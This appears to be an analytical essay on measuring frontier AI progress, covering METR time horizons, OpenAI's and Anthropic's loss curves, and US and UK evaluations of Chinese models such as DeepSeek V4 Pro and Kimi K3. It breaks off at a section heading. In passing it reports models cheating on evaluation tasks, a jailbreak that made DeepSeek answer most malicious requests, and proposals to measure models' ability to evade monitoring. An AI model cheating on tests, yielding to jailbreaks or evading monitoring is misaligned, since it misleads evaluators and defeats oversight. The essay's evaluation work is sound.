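METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, as measured on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls this finding the most important news about AI risk in years. METR thinks that AI's help with research is the main reason the faster pace has continued. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic had simply begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI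 did. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because an index can show when a developer sped up but not why, and METR's reasons are in passages that Anthropic redacted.

### METR's time horizon

An ECI score of 157 means nothing to someone who hasn't used other models with known scores. METR's measure has a more familiar unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

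1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, in a scaffold that METR has chosen and adjusted on separate practice tasks.
3. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

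One way to write the curve is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This has the same form as Ho and colleagues' formula, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. The difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas an index infers it from the models' own scores.

Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If β were 0.8, its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes and its 98% horizon about one minute. The last figure extrapolates far along the curve, and METR doesn't report horizons near that level because they would require many more very short tasks. But it helps show why a company can't hand over all its two-hour jobs to a model with a two-hour 50% horizon.

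The measure is easy to misread in other ways. It is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. All of them have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work.

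A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks whose individual success rates vary widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group.

### The limits of the task list

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-5 passed two hours that August. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

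The conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between the two scales offers a rough guess at later values:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

One unit of C is about 24 ECI points, so Fable 5's score of 162.5 corresponds to C ≈ 3.17 and a horizon of about 21 hours. That horizon is an extrapolation into the range that METR doesn't trust. Even for GPT-5, the conversion gives three hours, but METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

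METR needs tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes. If a model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to show where the curve crosses 50%, and the result depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. For example, METR (2026) describes a mistake its staff made in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Writing longer tasks would help, but timing people on a 40-hour task means paying each of them for a week.

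METR published an enlarged set of results in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker where the work called for judgment. They designed no new evaluations that METR's staff considered useful when asked to do so, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

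The horizons in METR's earlier plot were doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. The ECI implies nearly the same rate. Ho and colleagues equate a doubling with about 4.5 ECI points, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 3.8 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's data and both measures draw heavily on programming.

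### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss doesn't involve tasks at all. A tester gives the base model a text it has never seen and records the probability p_i that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published it for the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures. The last column below converts them into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the figures use natural logarithms and are averaged over tokens.

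| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Models that OpenAI expects to have "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small because most tokens are easy to predict, particularly in computer code, which is what OpenAI used. A modest fall in the average can reflect a large improvement on the few difficult ones.

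Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a network to compress text. Compression is equivalent to prediction because an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p, so better predictions make a shorter file. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure and use it in common safety standards, and judged this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

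However, nobody has shown how to predict a model's specific abilities from its loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess.

### A sevenfold change of slope

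Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's 13 figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

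Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts diminishing returns from extra parameters and training text, so a steeper fall in loss needs an explanation, such as much faster growth in compute or better training methods.

The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article that an AI system wrote and a human editor reviews. Because the earlier slope is the denominator and is small, slight changes in it change the factor substantially. If that slope were 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the factor would be four.

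Mowshowitz points out that the earlier stretch was flat, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also notes that OpenAI acknowledges its set of unseen text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible.

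In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and then had a method worth scaling with the computing power it already had. The next large step followed five or six months later, which is consistent with outside estimates that the biggest training runs take three or four months.

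gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. That seems right. It accounts for both the flat stretch and the timing of the break without assuming that AI has transformed AI research. It also leads to a different forecast. A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used up the backlog, whereas Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year well into 2027, catching up will no longer be enough to explain it.

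### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal as a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone.

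Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders relying on public indices would have seen no sign of it.

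Kaplan sees real advantages in loss. He calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out:

- Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can shift the number by changing how it arranges training or formats the evaluation.
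- A limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) draws on Kaplan's post to raise another problem, which is that a company waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

There is good evidence for the first point. The table sets OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's.

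| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 18 to 22 points higher on capability, which is well over a year of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have almost equal losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic calculates the AECI itself and is a party to the argument, but Epoch AI's public index ranks the models in the same order in every case.

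Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it may appear, since Pachocki's limits already allowed for measurements other than loss. Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to set a limit by loss alone, but they don't justify developers keeping their losses secret. Kaplan evidently agrees, having published Anthropic's.

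### Why the indices didn't jump

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break in early 2026, although both should show some effect if OpenAI's base models began improving seven times as fast then. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a research note that METR says has had less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organization's view.

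Their idea, as Techkoll reports it, is that benchmark results depend on the quality of the base model, which loss measures, and on how well the model uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before it answers. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress. The balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI.

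This fits well with gw's account, which explains why OpenAI's loss fell when it did, while the METR note explains why the indices stayed on trend. In 2024 and 2025, reasoning raised OpenAI's scores while pretraining did not advance. In 2026 pretraining contributed more and reasoning may have contributed less, so the total could have risen at a steady rate throughout. If so, a developer that improved quickly in both at once should produce a visible break in the indices.

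The note's explanation also doesn't rule out a hidden acceleration. METR says capability is getting harder to measure, and tests on which the best models already score near the maximum may not show faster progress. A smooth index in 2026 is therefore only moderate evidence that nothing unusual happened.

### Why one company's loss can't be set against another's

Putting OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves on one chart would not show which company is ahead, because each company measured loss on its own code. Any model has a much lower loss on a repetitive configuration file than on a page of poetry, so a company with more predictable code would seem to have better models.

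The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, causes a separate problem. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, so that −ln p totals 250 over the passage for each. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, and the second's into 200.

First model: 250 / 250 = 1.00 per token

Second model: 250 / 200 = 1.25 per token

The second model seems 25% worse but is exactly as good. If both models are scored on the same text, dividing by the number of characters gives 0.25 for both.

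A change of tokenizer can distort comparisons within one company as well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer generally needs fewer tokens for the same text, so an uncorrected chart would make GPT-4o look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. This would flatten the earlier part of the curve and exaggerate the sevenfold change. The tokenizer change couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, two years later.

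Outsiders can compare how the slope of each company's loss curve changes over time. METR finds that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, appears to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The difference also supports the view that OpenAI was catching up, but only weakly, because the comparison covers just two companies and uses a different set of text for each.

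### Ranking the measures

A capability index is the best starting point for judging a released model because it is based on models' results across many tests. A time horizon covers a narrower range of work but has a unit that people understand. Pretraining loss comes next, since it closely tracks changes across one developer's base models and can reveal them to outsiders before any product does.

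Training compute ranks lower, and parameter counts rank last. Compute explains a large share of frontier performance in models up to early 2025. But 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so an observer who used it to find the strongest models would have missed some of them.

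| Measure | What it tracks | What breaks it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Overall performance on many benchmarks | Uneven models, mixed test settings, a narrow choice of tests | Anyone with the published scores; testers with access can rerun the benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Length of well-specified software tasks a model can complete | Too few long tasks, work that needs judgment | METR, which publishes its data and code; other evaluators with enough money |
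| Pretraining loss | Strength of the base model within one developer's series | Reinforcement learning, a different text or tokenizer | The developer, or anyone if it releases the base model |
| Training compute | Scale of the training run | Better methods, distillation, compute used to answer | Outsiders can estimate it from active parameters and training tokens |
| Parameter count | Memory needed, and room for facts | Mixture-of-experts designs, differences in data and training | Anyone if the weights are public; otherwise only the developer |

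## How governments have judged rival countries' models

When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, foreign governments had a parameter count but no documented model of that size to test. Most leading Chinese developers now publish their models' weights, so a government with enough AI chips can download a model and measure it. In the United States, President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results.

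### The first published results

CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department and saw the testing. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. So when Nvidia's shares fell that January over a training cost, the government had, or would soon have, direct measurements of the model that investors lacked.

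CAISI's first public comparison, published on September 30, 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested. An American model that performed about as well as V3.1 cost 35% less to use on average. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

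Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI more cautiously described the results as preliminary (MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*).

In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released the month before. The model scored far below GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges (40.0 to 73.5), and somewhat below it on the software test SWE-bench Verified (56.2 to 63.0). The two models nearly tied on MMLU-Pro, and K2 Thinking scored higher on SMT 2025, a set of high-school competition math problems (93.1 to 91.8).

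CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. Whether the improvement is modest is a matter of judgment. In December 2025 data from Epoch AI, K2 Thinking scores 6.5 points higher than V3.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or five to six months of progress at the recent rate. But V3.1 can answer with or without a reasoning stage, and CAISI and Epoch AI may have tested it in different modes.

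### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, is the clearest example of an official test disagreeing with an announcement. DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
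|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-style science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
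| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The last five rows support DeepSeek's claim: V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them and came within a point on the other. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the first three rows, which are benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out. On those, V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 behind GPT-5.5.

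Part of the contrast comes from measuring in percentage points. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 6 points on GPQA Diamond and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2. The two leads are much closer when measured in odds, since GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were 2.7 times V4 Pro's on GPQA Diamond and 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI's overall scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 800 for V4 Pro. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds and GPT-5.5 had about 12 times. A factor of 12 can be consistent with 2.7 and 4.4 because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and averaging over them hides much of the difference. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a test 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, for a score of 46%. A model rated 460 points higher would solve them 99% and 20% of the time and score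 about 60%, so the odds calculated from its overall score would be only 1.7 times V4 Pro's.

Contamination might partly explain why V4 Pro did worse on these tests, since PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held out, while the mathematics tests are public. It can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on a public collection of challenges. The model may have been weaker at the kinds of work that DeepSeek's table didn't cover.

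### How CAISI ran the comparison

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro failed. (It did pick them for one chart, which sets DeepSeek's favorable results beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The overall score uses the whole suite.)

It ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning effort. To check that the installation worked, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. This check is useful because a badly configured model would score low everywhere, but it covers only a question-and-answer test. Two of V4 Pro's three worst results came from tests in which the model works through many steps in a scaffold.

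For those tests CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same budget per task, which was 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model reads counts as a fraction of a token it writes, roughly in line with the difference in price. Using the same setup for every model avoids the mismatch that undermined Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, though the scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

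CAISI's cost comparison favored DeepSeek. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 Pro and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, with an overall score of 749. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. List prices alone would not have shown which model was cheaper to use, because V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 versus $0.75 per million tokens) but less for output ($3.48 versus $4.50). Seven months earlier, CAISI had found the American model in its comparison cheaper, so the office was at least willing to publish a new result that its secretary would not have wanted.

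### Objections to the eight months

Nobody outside the US government can rerun PortBench, because CAISI can't publish the questions without spoiling the test. Outsiders have to trust the 44% figure, which is a problem when CAISI works for a department whose secretary had already declared the winner. Allied governments could share some of the work, as Britain did in July, and results from two governments would be harder to dismiss.

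The cyber score is also an estimate. V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 hacking challenges, and CAISI used its statistical model to infer how V4 Pro would have done on the rest.

That estimate has a large effect on the overall result because of how CAISI weights its tests. CAISI gives each of five domains (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) a fifth of the total, and splits that fifth equally among the domain's benchmarks. With the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 get 20% each because each is the only test in its domain. PortBench gets 10%, and each mathematics test gets less than 7%. V4 Pro did worst on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which together make up half the weight. Equal weighting is a reasonable default, but someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could use the same data to argue for a much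 smaller gap.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. Some of the apparent drop in China's lag, from eight months to six in one spring, could come from the change of test suite, because the July report has no abstract reasoning tests and V4 Pro had done badly in that domain. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4 Pro. CAISI measured it as significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 on that test, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

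CAISI took care in testing GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

### How to count the months

Journalists and officials repeat a lag in months because it is easy to understand, but they rarely mention the choice it depends on.

CAISI's method puts V4 Pro about eight months behind American models, and Epoch AI's puts it about five months behind. The two organizations agree about V4 Pro's capability, since CAISI found that it most resembled GPT-5 and Epoch AI's index gives V4 Pro 149.2 and GPT-5 150. But they count from different dates. CAISI counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, treating models within one index point as equal. That day came in November, just before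 the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model with a clearly higher score.

Using its own rule for measuring the gap, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Another Epoch AI analysis, from May 2026, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It described the average gap of eight index points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An analyst could therefore honestly report the same difference in capability as four months or eight.

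Other tests from the period gave broadly similar results. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as good at working autonomously as the frontier models of late 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

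### Kimi K3 and the end of America's lead

By the spring of 2026 many analysts thought a chip shortage would keep Chinese developers behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) called them "compute-poor" and noted that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. In July SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier."

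Moonshot released Kimi K3 about a week later. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, conceded that a small, talented team had made up for much of the compute deficit through better research, and added that Chinese companies can rent chips outside China (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3*). K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast technically held, but by a much narrower margin than its confident wording suggested.

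Many reporters went further. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It recalled CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek trailed by eight months and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Its evidence was K3's price and its places in two Arena rankings. CAISI had based its estimate on tests in five domains, which don't measure the same thing, so comparing that estimate with K3's price and rankings can't show how the gap changed.

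The Information described K3 as impressive, citing its 2.8 trillion parameters and its Arena result.

Moonshot's own table covered more areas but still had large gaps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that 24 of the table's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work. None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and none seriously tested advanced mathematics. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

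In independent tests soon afterward, K3 solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90% (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). V4 Pro had done badly when the questions were secret, but K3 shows that Chinese models don't always do so. It came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work that Artificial Analysis runs. K3 took nearly an hour per task on that test and cost more than Opus 4.8, although Artificial Analysis (2026) had found it about half as expensive as Opus 4.8 on its main index.

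Estimates of the gap after K3 varied accordingly. They include scaling01's, Mowshowitz's in *On Kimi K3*, and one that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave in an interview (Froman and McGuire (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute gave an estimate at the low end, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

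| Source | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | "A matter of weeks" | Overall judgment |
| scaling01 | About 1.5 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Early estimate of K3's score on Epoch AI's index |
| Mowshowitz | At least 4 months, probably about 6 | Overall judgment |
| McGuire | 6 to 8 months | Overall judgment |

The two figures from scaling01 differ more than threefold, even though the same analyst used the same method for the same model. Coding and agent tasks, where K3 is strongest, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch AI's index includes more of the mathematics on which K3 did badly. Epoch AI's later score for K3, 157.3, implies a lag of about four and a half months, so "several months" was a better description than "weeks".

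News reports have continued to disagree about whether China is catching up. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), a wire story on ABC News, reported that China was closing the gap. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

Some estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% (The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. A percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 3% below GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME and 44% below it on PortBench.

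### One model, several policies

Within days, people cited K3 as evidence for quite different policies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called its first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking "concerning". He blamed American restrictions such as bans on new data centers and the push for federal approval of new models (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were spending on AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*).

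People drew opposite conclusions about export controls from K3. The Decoder reported new doubts about whether the controls worked at all, since Moonshot had come so close to the frontier with about 300 employees. The former official in Just Security wanted them tightened, citing a White House statement that Moonshot had obtained advanced chips through clusters in Thailand and had distilled Fable 5. K3's test scores don't resolve this disagreement, because they measure how good the model is, not which chips Moonshot used or how good K3 would have been without them.

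### The joint British and American test

On July 23, a week after K3's launch and before its weights were public, the UK and US governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only cyberattack skills, and only some of those, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack and scores points for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never reached it, while the top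 American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Full successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
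| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the averages are better evidence of the gap than the count of successes. The one success still matters for security because an attacker can try again. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm, so a well-run network would be harder to attack.

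The governments tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Customers get versions with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who downloads its weights can try to remove them. The comparison is fair for judging which country has built the more capable model, but it overstates how much the American models would help a criminal relative to K3.

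A model can also score far below its rivals while being only a few months behind them. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both new tests. If that holds for other cyber tasks, K3 was no more than about five months behind the public American frontier, in line with estimates of its overall lag. The gap in scores was large because American models had improved very fast at hacking in those months.

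### From a cyber test to a general claim

After CAISI's new assessment came out, and a week after calling K3 concerning, Sacks wrote that the panic over it had to stop, that American models were still ahead, and that the lead was even larger if unreleased models were counted. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) ("The panic over Kimi must stop") reports that he presented the assessment as confirmation and backed Lutnick, who had also cited it. Sacks continued to favor light regulation, which he had proposed as the remedy when K3 seemed to have caught up and now credited for American success when K3 seemed to be behind.

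This stretched the result, because the joint assessment could support only a claim about hacking. Sacks also mentioned K3's heavy use of tokens and the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither measures capability. The general claim was still correct, as Epoch AI's index and FrontierMath show. But someone who treated the cyber scores as typical would think K3 was further behind than it was, and someone who relied on Arena's coding ranking would think it had caught up.

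Froman and McGuire, who are outside government, made the same leap when they answered Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. They cited the joint assessment and no other test results.

The two institutes updated their page on August 12, but it still covered only cyber skills. The next day Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI's condition. Khanna (2026) cites reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments. One CAISI head had lost the job in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. The only government evidence in the letter about K3's abilities is the cyber assessment.

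### Did headline figures change official estimates?

The evidence that headline figures changed what officials said is much stronger than the evidence that they changed what agencies measured. Sacks reacted to a leaderboard ranking within a day. CAISI, by contrast, had DeepSeek's table, which implied a lag of two months, but it reported a lag of eight months.

Parameter counts hardly appear in the American documents. NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek results, CAISI's evaluations of K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the joint assessment of K3 include none. Khanna's letter calls K3 China's "most complex AI model to date" but doesn't give its size. Officials elsewhere use parameter counts, as in the Beijing government's announcement of K3 and the EU AI Act's criteria for systemic risk.

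Khanna's letter is the clearest case of an outside estimate entering an official document. It says that Chinese models are "potentially only 3-6 months behind" and attributes this to "some experts" who based it on models like K3. The nearest footnote cites a CNN explainer about Kimi. However, the letter contains a member of Congress's questions, not an agency's revised assessment. Its estimate is also close to what Epoch AI's index implies.

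Publicity may have had more effect on the speed of testing. R1's results took months to come out, while K3's took a week. K3 was also the first Chinese model to receive a separate assessment from UK AISI, according to Just Security. The attention K3 attracted may explain the hurry, but so may its planned release as an open model on July 27, after which no government could have withdrawn it.

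## What evaluators should require developers to disclose

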